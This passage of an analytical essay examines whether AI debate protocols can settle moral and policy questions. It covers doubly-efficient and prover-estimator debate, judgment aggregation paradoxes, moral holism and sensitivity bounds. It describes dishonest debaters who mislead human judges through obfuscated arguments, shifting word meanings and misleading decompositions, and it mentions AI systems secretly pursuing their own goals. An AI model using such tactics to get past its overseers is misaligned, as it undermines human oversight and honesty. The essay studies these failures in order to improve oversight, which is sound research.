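change in M's chance of returning yes ≤ K × largest change in O's chance of answering yes to any query

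where both changes come from replacing O with O′. When K is 1, altering every forecast by up to one percentage point can alter the output by at most one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The average changes little if a few answers are slightly off, but a single answer can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They consider the second statistic hardly worth asking for. People do care, however, about a similarly fragile rule, that a rent cap must treat all 1,000 households fairly. Suppose the procedure M asks the human judge O about each household and returns yes only if every answer is yes. M is certain to return yes if O is certain to answer yes each time, but does so only about 37% of the time if the chance of a yes falls to 99.9% for each household. K, which bounds how much M's result can shift when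 O's answers shift slightly, is 1,000 for this rule. It would be 1 if M asked about only one household, chosen at random.

For any problem that a K-Lipschitz M can decide, Theorem 6.2 guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. It also guarantees that the number of human answers is proportional to K², however many steps M has. Repeating the debate 101 times independently and taking the majority result raises a 3/5 chance of winning to about 98%.

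The constants are enormous. The proof sets a number d equal to 150K, allows Alice's forecast to differ from the verifier's survey by less than 1/(4d), and has the verifier collect 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. For K = 1:

- d is 150
- the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points
- the survey needs about 20 million answers.

For the rule that the cap must treat all 1,000 households fairly, the survey would need about 20 trillion answers, while asking one person about every household takes 1,000. The theorem saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

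These constants make the proof work, but they are not estimates of what a real debate would need. An ordinary opinion poll needs roughly 350,000 respondents for a margin of error of 1/600, and about 1,100 for a margin of three percentage points. A practical version would presumably accept a wider tolerance, which would let Alice distort each forecast a little. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked proof written in the proof language Lean, confirms that the protocol is correct, though with different constants and a slightly different version of the Lipschitz condition.

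Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that debate needs a "correct and unbiased" human oracle, which limits where people can use it. But Theorem 6.2 also holds for a biased population, provided that each query has a stable frequency of yes answers for Alice to forecast.

### Questions between one third and two thirds

With a random oracle, M may return yes on one run and no on the next, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer by the probability that M returns yes. The right answer is yes if that probability is above 2/3 and no if it is below 1/3. M decides a problem only if every question in it meets one of these two conditions.

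If M asks a random citizen whether the city should cap rents, the correct answer is by definition yes if 70% of citizens would say yes, and no if only 30% would. If 55% would say yes, neither answer is correct and Theorem 6.2 guarantees nothing. This gap matters for policy because people tend to want help with the questions on which opinion is close. Most computer scientists would see it as a technicality because they can usually design a random algorithm that avoids it, but nobody can choose how divided a population is about rent control.

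One can narrow the gap by rewriting M to run the old version 101 times and return the majority result. If the old M returned yes 55% of the time, the new one does so about 84% of the time, and yes becomes the correct answer. However, the new M can be about eight times as sensitive to errors in the forecasts, so the verifier needs about 65 times as many human answers. The rewrite also adds the political principle that a bare majority settles the matter. People who think a city needs broader support before it limits what owners may charge would reject that principle. If opinion is split exactly in half, repetition does not help.

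A debate about an evenly split question still ends in a yes or a no. Most of the proof of Theorem 6.2 applies to such a question, because its calculations use the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 only in their last lines. If M returns yes half the time, these calculations imply that debates between two honest players end in yes between about 47% and 55% of the time. A developer could therefore represent the division fairly by running the debate many times and publishing the share of yeses. The verdict from a single run would be close to a coin toss.

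Even the share of yes answers doesn't show why the answers are split. O returns yes half the time if half the population is sure that a clause is fair and the other half is sure that it isn't, if everyone is undecided and answers differently from one day to the next, or if the word "fair" is too vague to settle the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to separate inherent randomness from a lack of knowledge, and they wonder whether debate could use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

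### Three judges and two conditions

When a question has parts, the answer can also depend on how M collects people's opinions. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, observed that a court can be incoherent even if each of its judges is coherent. Their standard example, which List and Pettit (2002) also use in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, is a contract case in which the defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. Of three judges, one accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one accepts only that the defendant broke it. A majority therefore accepts each point, which together would make the defendant liable, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

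A question of justice can have the same structure. Suppose three judges agree that a rent cap is just if and only if tenants' need is serious enough to justify it (P) and the cap shares the cost fairly among landlords (Q).

| Judge | P: serious enough need? | Q: cost shared fairly? | Is the cap just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

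Nobody in the table is being irrational. Yet M can return very different results from these opinions, depending on how it consults the judges:

| What M does | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| Asks one judge, drawn at random, whether the cap is just | 1/3 |
| Draws one judge and asks that judge about both P and Q | 1/3 |
| Draws a judge for P, then draws again for Q | 4/9 |
| Takes a majority vote on P and another on Q | 1 |
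| Takes a majority vote on whether the cap is just | 0 |

The figure of 4/9 arises because the random oracle draws a new judge for every query. Each condition has a 2/3 chance of a yes, so four of the nine equally likely pairs of judges produce two yeses. In one of those four, Ben answers about P and Chloe answers about Q, so the cap passes even though both of them think it unjust.

Theorem 6.2 doesn't apply to those procedures because 1/3 and 4/9 are neither above 2/3 nor below 1/3. It does apply to the votes, because M can approximate a majority vote by taking the majority of 101 random answers to a question. More than 99.9% of the time, M then returns "yes" if it takes separate votes on P and Q, and "no" if it takes a vote on the conclusion. With the same three judges, an honest debater can therefore defend "the cap is just" under one set of instructions and "the cap is not just" under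 another, and the guarantee holds in full both times.

The mismatch can be worse. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, but each condition has majority support, and voting on the conditions separately would commit them to buying the device. Drawing a worker at random for each condition gives a yes 8/27 of the time, or about 30%, which is a no under Theorem 6.2. With six workers and six conditions, and each worker still rejecting a different one, the same procedure gives a yes 33.5% of the time. That is just above 1/3, so the theorem no longer gives a no, even though all six workers oppose the purchase.

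*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a follow-up paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), describes this line of theory as aiming to guarantee "the correctness of human judgements". To apply that guarantee to Anna, Ben and Chloe, someone first has to specify which judgement is the group's.

### Choosing how to combine opinions

List and Pettit prove that a better voting rule can't remove the problem. They require the rule to work for every combination of rational individual views and to treat all people alike and all propositions alike. The group's views must also be as rational as each member's, meaning that the group takes a side on every proposition, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. No rule can meet all these requirements, even when the group votes only on two conditions and on whether both hold.

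A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the demands. For example, majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group then always agrees with the person in the middle. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring people closer to such a pattern, though they note doubts about whether it does.

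Full agreement may take a great deal of discussion. Nayebi gives an upper bound on the number of messages that fully rational agents need to reach nearly the same estimate when they start with different assumptions about what is likely. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world, and a policy question that depends on fifty unknown yes-or-no facts has more than 10¹⁵ of them. Nayebi's agents also know what quantity they are trying to estimate. Ruth and Samuel already agree on all the facts about Tom but disagree about what those facts justify, so messages about the facts would not resolve their disagreement.

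Another option is to give some propositions priority. The group votes on P and Q and accepts whatever follows, even if most members reject it. Anyone who writes an M that takes a vote on each sub-question and then combines the results has chosen this option, perhaps without noticing. In a contract case, legal doctrine determines which questions come first. Kornhauser and Sager argue in *The Many as One* (2004) that moral questions have no such fixed order, because people may be more committed to a conclusion than to any argument for it.

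Kornhauser and Sager describe a community with three equal groups. One believes that abortion takes a person's life and wants to keep a restrictive law. The second wants to relax the law for the sake of gender equality and the third for the sake of personal autonomy, and each rejects the other's argument. Two-thirds of the community think the law unjust, but only one-third support each argument against it. An M that requires a majority for at least one argument would keep the law. If M instead put each argument to a newly drawn member of the community, it would answer yes to relaxing the law 5/9 of the time. Kornhauser and Sager hold that the shared conviction that the law is unjust can itself be the community's reason for changing it.

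They also distinguish preferences, such as the traveller's taste for warm places, from judgements, which are meant to be right by some standard outside the speaker. O records both as a yes, so it doesn't show whether a tenant supports a rent cap because she would like to pay less or because she thinks it just. A 55% majority is a fair reason to adopt the cap if people are expressing preferences, since majority rule counts everyone equally and satisfies more people than it disappoints, but if they are expressing judgements, it is at best weak evidence that the cap is just.

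*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that a court facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing, for example, whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. The people who run a debate could do the same before anyone argues about the rent cap. Judges who can already see where each method leads might vote for the one that gives the result they want, so the vote should come before anyone collects opinions on P and Q. The vote would at least make explicit a choice that is otherwise hidden in M.

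A group can also decline to take a side on some questions. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions will never contradict itself if it accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. With P, Q and their combination, k is 3, so acceptance takes more than two-thirds. P and Q each have exactly two-thirds, as does the denial that both hold, so Anna, Ben and Chloe would leave all three questions open. Their views as a group would be consistent, but List and Pettit warn that most groups that worked this way couldn't get anything done.

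### Options that nobody can rank

A single judge can also have good reason to leave a question open. Suppose the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali finds neither holiday better. If they were equally good, a $50 discount on Bali would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, the two are incomparable, at least for her, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

A judge who can answer only yes or no can still express this if asked suitable questions. She answers no when asked whether Bali is better, whether Alaska is better, and whether they are equally good. A debate about a rent cap could likewise be split into one debate on whether the cap is better than no cap and another on whether it is worse. Theorem 5.3, the guarantee for an oracle with fixed answers, covers both debates, and two nos would be a third possible verdict.

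A problem arises when M requires her to choose. She may pick Bali at full price over Alaska, but on another occasion pick Alaska over Bali with the discount. If M treats these choices as rankings and combines them, the result will imply that she would rather pay $50 more for the same trip to Bali. The debaters can defend every step, because the theorem allows O to be any function.

Vagueness is harder to handle by asking different questions. Most people might agree that a cap allowing rents to rise by 10% a year is not too strict, and that a cap allowing no rise during high inflation is. There may be no exact figure at which a cap becomes too strict. A judge with a fixed answer to every question must still switch somewhere, perhaps between 3.1% and 3.2%, and a faithful debate will reproduce her cutoff as if it were a fact about justice. The random oracle handles this better, because the share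 of people who call a cap too strict would probably fall gradually as the permitted increase rises. The range in which that share lies between 1/3 and 2/3 reasonably represents where the answer is unclear.

### Rewarding an honest "unknown"

Irving and colleagues advise rewarding a debater for a justified admission of ignorance, which would give debates a third answer. If no justification were required, a debater could escape any question by pleading ignorance.

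They use a game to show how an opponent could test the answer "unknown". Suppose a debate may last only 100 moves and the question is who would win a board game that may last longer. Alice answers "unknown", saying that 100 moves are too few to tell. They then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled in time; otherwise, Alice has justified her answer.

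In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that nobody can answer with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that the traveller can weigh against any advantage of Alaska that Alice names in reply. If he mentions the warm sea, Alice may mention the glaciers, and if the traveller can't weigh one against the other, Alice's answer stands. If he says Bali costs half as much, and the traveller decides that nothing in Alaska is worth the extra money, Bob wins.

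On political questions, this test may be too easy for Alice to pass. Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, and she needs only one loss that the judge can't weigh against the gains. If a policy gives tenants more security, for example, she can point to the retirement income that an elderly landlord would lose. A judge who is easily impressed by such comparisons would answer "unknown" to nearly every policy question, while a judge who dislikes indecision would push the debaters into definite answers they can't support. Deciding how much conflict between values makes a question unanswerable is itself a value judgment, and the debate doesn't test the judge's decision.

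Irving and colleagues write that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that "we can never know anything for certain". They expected people to notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. The opposite failure would be harder to notice: one debater gives a confident answer when it should admit ignorance, and the other can't win by pointing this out.

Researchers could test for the more visible failure with moral questions that hardly anyone finds difficult, such as whether it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent to amuse a crowd. If a debater can win with "unknown" on such a question, the judge is too lenient. Passing this test would not show whether "unknown" is the right answer on rent control. That answer is also not neutral in practice, because a council that acts only on a definite yes will leave rents uncapped whenever a debate ends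 in "unknown".

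## Whether moral questions break down into steps a judge can settle

A council that gets the answer "unknown" when it asks whether a rent cap is just may hope to make progress by splitting the question into smaller ones. Splitting worked for counting the primes below 16 because adding the counts for the two halves gives the right total whenever both counts are right. A debate about justice that works by splitting also needs a rule for combining the right answers to the smaller questions into the right answer to the original one.

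### The rule that combines the answers

Li and colleagues define such a rule exactly. Call it F. It takes a question x, a list of sub-questions y₁, …, y_q, and a yes or no answer to each, z₁, …, z_q. F either rejects the split or returns a yes or no. For every split it accepts, it must meet this condition:

if every zᵢ is the right answer to yᵢ, then F(x, y, z) is the right answer to x

Everyone must agree on F before the debate begins, and people must be able to check easily that F meets the condition. The debaters can split the sub-questions again in the same way, so a debate of depth d has d rounds of splitting between the original question and a leaf judgement.

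F, the rule that turns answers about the parts into a verdict on the whole, comes from a theorem in arithmetic and from legal doctrine in a contract case. Li and colleagues use an example from social science, where everyone agrees to accept a modelling assumption if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. In ethics, such a rule is already a large part of a moral theory. A utilitarian adds up gains and losses, while someone who believes in rights asks whether the act violates any, so they could agree on every sub-question about a rent cap and still reach opposite verdicts.

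The dispute between Ruth and Samuel over Maya's promise shows how easily F can hide a moral disagreement. Under M, the instructions for their debate, each had to say whether leaving Tom no worse off was enough to excuse a broken promise. Suppose somebody deletes that question and writes Ruth's view into F, so that F returns yes whenever Tom would be no worse off. Only factual questions remain, and Ruth and Samuel agree on all of them. The debate looks free of moral controversy because whoever changed F has settled the controversy in Ruth's favour.

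The condition holds automatically if the right answer to x is defined as whatever F returns, but if x has a right answer independent of F, such as the judge's reflective answer, the condition is a substantive claim about ethics and may be false.

Debaters can mislead a judge by breaking a problem down in the wrong way. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. The dishonest side often used this tactic, making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The researchers therefore let debaters object to the structure of an argument as well as to its parts. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a "meta-debate", an extra question in each round about which answer the sub-answers support.

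This lets Bob attack the instructions themselves, which he could not do in doubly-efficient debate. But the judge then has to decide whether security for tenants, losses for landlords and a smaller supply of housing together make the cap unjust, which is almost the question the council started with.

### Reasons that change from case to case

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that moral judgement does not depend on principles. He starts from holism about reasons, the view that a fact can favour an act in one case and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but that reason disappears if I learn that you stole it from a library. Maya's promise is a reason for her to help Tom move house, but it would not be if he had threatened her to get it. The absence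 of threats is a condition for the promise to count, not a further reason to help.

Holism rules out any F that gives each consideration a fixed weight and adds up the weights. But F can be any function of the answers, so it can include a rule such as "Count the promise only if Tom made no threats." The difficulty comes from Dancy's further view that nobody can list in advance everything that might stop a reason from counting. If he is right, every F that people could write down will miss some condition, and when that condition matters, F will return the wrong verdict from correct sub-answers.

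Replacing the list with the single question "Does anything about this case stop the promise from counting?" leaves a sub-question about as large as the original, because a judge needs to know the whole case to answer it.

Some of Dancy's critics reply that people who learn a moral word go on to apply it to new cases, so they must have learned a pattern. This seems right, but people may be able to learn a pattern from examples even if nobody can state it. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data, and they say debate focuses on the first. If moral judgement is mostly generalising from data, an experienced judge may be right about a case without having an argument that a debater could break into steps.

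A judge's verdicts on cases can also conflict with the principles she accepts. Suppose she agrees that when we can't save everyone, we should save as many people as possible. She also thinks that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. An F that applies the principle to the surgeon's case returns the opposite verdict. Because her answers contradict each other, no F can break the case down this way and match all of them.

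She would probably qualify the principle, though at other times she might keep it and give up her verdict on the case. Either way, she makes her answers consistent by noticing the conflict and thinking about it. But the definition of F requires the right answers to be consistent at every level before the debate starts.

### Words that change their meaning

Even a sound rule fails if a word changes meaning between sub-questions, as "worse off" could in Maya's case. Barnes and colleagues found that when a dishonest debater is challenged on a claim or on what supposedly follows from it, the debater gives the word whichever meaning protects the part being challenged.

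In one of their physics debates, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not, and only the total matters for a spill. The honest debater found this hard to explain within the tight character limit.

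Cross-examination helps here because Bob can question a copy of Alice that doesn't know which half he will attack. In Maya's case, he could ask it whether "worse off" covers hurt feelings. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that Tom would be no worse off. If it says no, he attacks the claim that leaving Tom no worse off excuses the broken promise. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

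Cross-examination works if Alice can say what she means in a text short enough for the judge to read. She can't do this for many moral terms. Two people can argue for years about what "dignity" or "exploitation" covers, and much of the argument is about what is wrong rather than about words. Cross-examination also establishes only what Alice means, so a judge who reads the agreed definition may still use the word in her own way.

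The experiments also provide little evidence about questions where the right answer is in dispute, because the researchers deliberately avoided them and chose physics puzzles with one clearly right answer. Several puzzles that had seemed promising caused trouble when the researchers, while constructing the dishonest argument, found a fairly reasonable case for a different answer. Avoiding disputed questions was sensible for testing debate, but on a moral question we should expect to find a reasonable case for more than one answer.

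### Can every judgement be written out in steps?

One could reply that brains make moral judgements by carrying out computations, so the extended Church–Turing argument in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies to these judgements too. A version of the judgement in small steps must then exist, though it may be far too long to write out. For example, if it needs the square of the original number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

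The thesis implies that some procedure reproduces the verdicts of an experienced judge, but that procedure might simulate her brain one neuron at a time. Each step would be easy to check, but none would be about promises or fairness. Checking every step would show that the simulation was accurate, but not whether her verdict was right. Dancy could accept the thesis without changing his position, because his claim that moral judgment doesn't depend on moral principles is compatible with brains producing it.

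A better reply is that F may reject a split, and a debater whose split is rejected loses at once. If Alice argues about Maya's promise and leaves out Tom's threats, F can reject her argument. Li and colleagues let F reject even correct splits that are hard to verify, and they think F can still be useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

This protects a cautious judge against misleading arguments, but it doesn't supply good ones. A judge who shares Dancy's doubts might reject every way of splitting a moral question, and debate would then never settle one. Ruth and Samuel would also disagree about which splits to reject. Samuel would reject any split that left out whether Maya had asked Tom, while Ruth would see nothing wrong with leaving that out.

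### Flaws that neither debater can find

If the judges agree on F and accept Alice's split, Bob still has to find the false sub-claim. This can be too hard even when he knows there is one.

The standard example of an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither debater can locate, comes from factoring. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that widely used encryption relies on it. Alice divides the range of possible factors into a thousand intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from the quick test that she is wrong about at least one interval, but neither knows which. If her opponent, Bob, challenges one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

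Policy questions can have the same form. Suppose Alice defends a housing bill by claiming, street by street, that no household loses support under it. The budget shows that total support will fall while the number of households stays the same, so at least one household must lose support. If the debaters can't work out which one, Bob is in the same position as with the factors.

Barnes and Christiano found they could apparently build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Their recipe is to keep adding sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough of these, a debater with a false answer has plenty of false but plausible claims to build on. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two honest arguments that the researchers had only partly written out already had about thirty claims each, and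 judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable for physics, and it seems much less reasonable for a claim about what landlords owe their tenants.

They concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws.

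### Letting Bob state probabilities

In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make robustness a formal condition. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until a human judge can check the last claim directly. In each round, if Alice has the direction right, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error.

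Suppose Alice claims that under the housing bill, no household loses in any of ten districts. Bob thinks exactly one of the ten claims is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so she will probably pick a district where the claim is true, and Bob's estimate is then only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that district into ten and does the same again, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

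But suppose the bill really harms nobody. Bob can give the same estimates, and an honest Alice can again show only that he is off by ten points on one district. The protocol can't distinguish her true argument from the false one, so it rejects both. To win, she needs an argument that would still hold despite some mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if it limits how fast errors grow:

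if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then F's result is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as co-authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

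Completeness requires a stable argument and an Alice who can answer every sub-question correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, because even if a dishonest Alice's argument is unstable, there is a Bob who wins against her on average with not much more computing power than she has. The protocol is therefore safe to use on a question with no stable argument, but it will reject some correct answers. Bob's extra work also grows with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims. That is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each claim has to be split into only a few.

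Training may not find these strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on the protocol, but this did not make the models truthful.

### How well a mistake can hide

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of problems but is simpler to run. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim and states an answer to every sub-question. F must turn these answers into the claim she is defending.
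2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-question at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues on that one.

At the bottom, a human judge answers the last question, and Alice loses if her answer was different.

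ρ depends on which sets of Alice's answers would overturn her result if every answer in the set were wrong. Each sub-question gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every such set must add up to at least 1. The weights are chosen to make their total across all sub-questions as small as possible. That total is ρ, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob picks each sub-question with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

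This works because, if Alice's claim is false and F is sound, some of her answers must be wrong, and correcting them all would overturn her result. So the wrong answers form one of the sets, and their total weight is at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He can do this without knowing which answer is false, though he must understand the argument's structure.

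Suppose F takes a majority vote of 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support her. She loses the majority only if she is wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 3.9. Li and colleagues give the figure as 4 for any two-thirds majority, so one random check exposes a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, ρ is 50, because a single mistake in any of the 50 is enough to overturn the result.

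Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 when ρ is 4 and 125,000 when ρ is 50. A 95% chance of catching a false claim would require 191 debates in the first case and about 374,000 in the second. Checking every leaf of a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would take 970,299 judgements.

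This protocol gives a guarantee for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does, but in the older protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays.

### Permissions, prohibitions and weighing

Li and colleagues define ρ for any rule that combines yes-or-no answers. They don't apply it to ethics, but we can use their definition to work out ρ for some common forms of moral argument.

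Suppose an act is permissible only if it breaks none of twelve moral constraints, such as those against lying, stealing and breaking promises. Alice says the act is permissible, so she has to say it breaks none of the twelve. A mistake about any one of them would overturn her verdict. Each constraint must therefore have a weight of 1, and ρ is 12. With q constraints, ρ is q.

Now suppose she says the act is impermissible because it breaks a promise. To overturn this, Bob has to show that the act does not break the promise. He knows exactly which claim to dispute, so ρ is 1.

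ρ measures how many places in an argument could contain a decisive mistake, not how much depends on one answer. In the argument about the promise, everything depends on one answer, yet ρ is as low as it can be.

A debate with a limit of 5 would therefore let Alice prove that an act is wrong but never that it is permissible, even when it is. If a developer treats every act not proved permissible as forbidden, the system will forbid too much because of the form of moral rules, not because of anything the judge believes. Raising the limit to 12 removes the bias but also the advantage of debate, because Bob would need 35 random checks for a 95% chance of finding the one broken constraint, while a person could check all twelve.

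The contrast is less sharp if the accusation needs further argument. For example, if a broken promise is wrong only when none of ten possible excuses applies, the claim that Maya acted wrongly has a ρ of 1 at the first level but 10 at the next, because Alice has to rule out every excuse. A defence that rests on a single excuse would take little work to check at that level. Whether an accusation or an acquittal is easier to defend depends on how the rules and exceptions are nested.

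Moral arguments that weigh many considerations can do much better. Suppose a rent cap is just if more than half of twenty equally important considerations favour it. If Alice says that fourteen do, her verdict is overturned only if at least four of those are wrong, and ρ is 3.5. If she says that eleven do, one mistake is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 11.

The method allows for considerations that differ in weight, as they usually do. Suppose security for tenants has a weight of 6 in favour of the cap, four lesser benefits have a weight of 1 each, and everyone agrees that the case against adds up to 6. The cap loses its lead if the claim about security is false, or if all four claims about the lesser benefits are false. Here ρ is 2, and Bob should check security half the time and one of the lesser benefits the other half.

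The drawback of these low figures is that F now contains the weights. People who argue about rent control often agree that tenants gain security and landlords lose income, but disagree about which matters more. Whoever gives security a weight of 6 in F has settled that question before the debate begins. According to Dancy, the right weight may also differ from one city to another.

Weighing is also easy to check only when one side is well ahead. A judge who finds the considerations nearly balanced is like someone with a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99. So this kind of debate is most efficient on moral questions that the judge finds fairly clear once she has seen the parts. These may include some politically divisive questions, since people on each side may find the answer obvious.

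Li and colleagues regard the limit on ρ as natural. They say we should distrust an argument that is highly sensitive to single pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step. Chen and colleagues gave a similar reason for requiring robustness. This seems to be sound advice about evidence, but it doesn't show that the constraints are the wrong moral rule, because it may just be difficult to know that an act is permissible.

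Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the relevant problems might divide into those that depend on every step being correct, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence, such as much of science. Computers could check the proofs, and debate could handle the rest. Moral constraints fit neither group well. A single violation is decisive, as one error is in a proof, but a proof checker can't detect it because deciding whether a constraint has been violated takes human judgement.

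### Why a cleverer protocol would not help much

Perhaps a better protocol could handle sensitive arguments cheaply. Li and colleagues prove that this is impossible as long as human judgement remains a black box. Suppose every split in a tree of depth d has a ρ at least as high as some fixed value, and that all the leaf questions are different. Then any method that gets the right result with probability at least 1 − e must make at least

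(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

queries to the oracle. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree. For three levels of twelve constraints each and a 5% risk of error, the minimum is 1,556 queries.

In the proof, an opponent knows which leaves a method tends to query. Because the method can query only a limited number of leaves, there is always a set that it rarely queries and whose answers, if changed, would overturn the result. The opponent changes those answers, and the method usually fails to detect the change.

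The bound counts Bob's predictions of human answers together with the judge's actual answers, so it doesn't contradict the result that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer. In that protocol, the debaters rather than the judge have to go through the whole tree.

The bound assumes that the leaf questions differ, so it might not apply to some ethical questions. If twelve constraints all depended on the same question, one query would settle them. More realistically, a judge's answers about different constraints may follow from a few underlying commitments, such as a strong belief in consent, and a protocol that used these commitments could predict many answers from a few. But the protocol would then rely on a description of how the judge's moral views fit together, which the oracle was meant to make unnecessary, and if Dancy is right, there may be no short description of them.

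### Considerations that overlap

Low sensitivity protects against wrong sub-answers, but not against F combining them badly when they are all right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

One plan for AI safety is to have AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. Somebody eventually has to combine many results into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, the risk is much higher, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

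Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. If the odds that the system is dangerous start even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers bring the risk down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and all ten papers are worthless, the risk is about 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing them in pairs may not reveal the dependence. They also doubt that splitting a question removes the need for difficult judgement, because somebody has to decide how relevant each experiment is, and experts disagree about that too. They still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in this kind of research an open question.

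Bowkis and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, before the corrected definition of stability and the October protocol. Both allow for related errors in the sub-answers. If ten of the papers in a majority vote are wrong for the same reason, Bob's chance of catching a false claim is still at least 1/ρ. But both assume an F that returns the right answer when all the sub-answers are right, an assumption that Bowkis and colleagues question.

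Independent evidence would help if judges could recognise it. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, though they were using a definition of stability that has since been corrected. They leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could accurately say if they are independent. In the comments, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as one that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but their ρ grows with the number of steps.

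In ethics, the same fault often takes the form of double counting. A supporter of the rent cap may cite tenants' fear of eviction, their need for a stable home, and the harm to children who have to change schools. A judge could accept all three as true. F has to treat them as three considerations or as one described three times, and if the case is close, that choice decides whether the cap is just. In the safety estimate, researchers could in principle learn how much the ten papers depend on each other by testing the assumption they share, but no experiment would show how many times the harm of changing schools should count.

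## When the debate changes the judge's standards

A judge who has never thought about children having to change schools may care about it much more after a debate on rent control. Perhaps she has learned something, or perhaps a skilled debater has worked on her feelings. The theorems leave no room for either, because they assume that her standards stay the same throughout. A real judge may fail to hold still in three ways:

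- Her verdict may depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.
- Her values may change during a debate.
- Her values may drift over the many debates she judges while a system is in training.

### A judge swayed by order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and the real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Part of the gap may exist because the second pair of stories was harder. AI judges can show the opposite pattern. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), the older model GPT-3.5 favoured whichever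 side spoke last, and Carro and colleagues' AI judge also favoured the second speaker.

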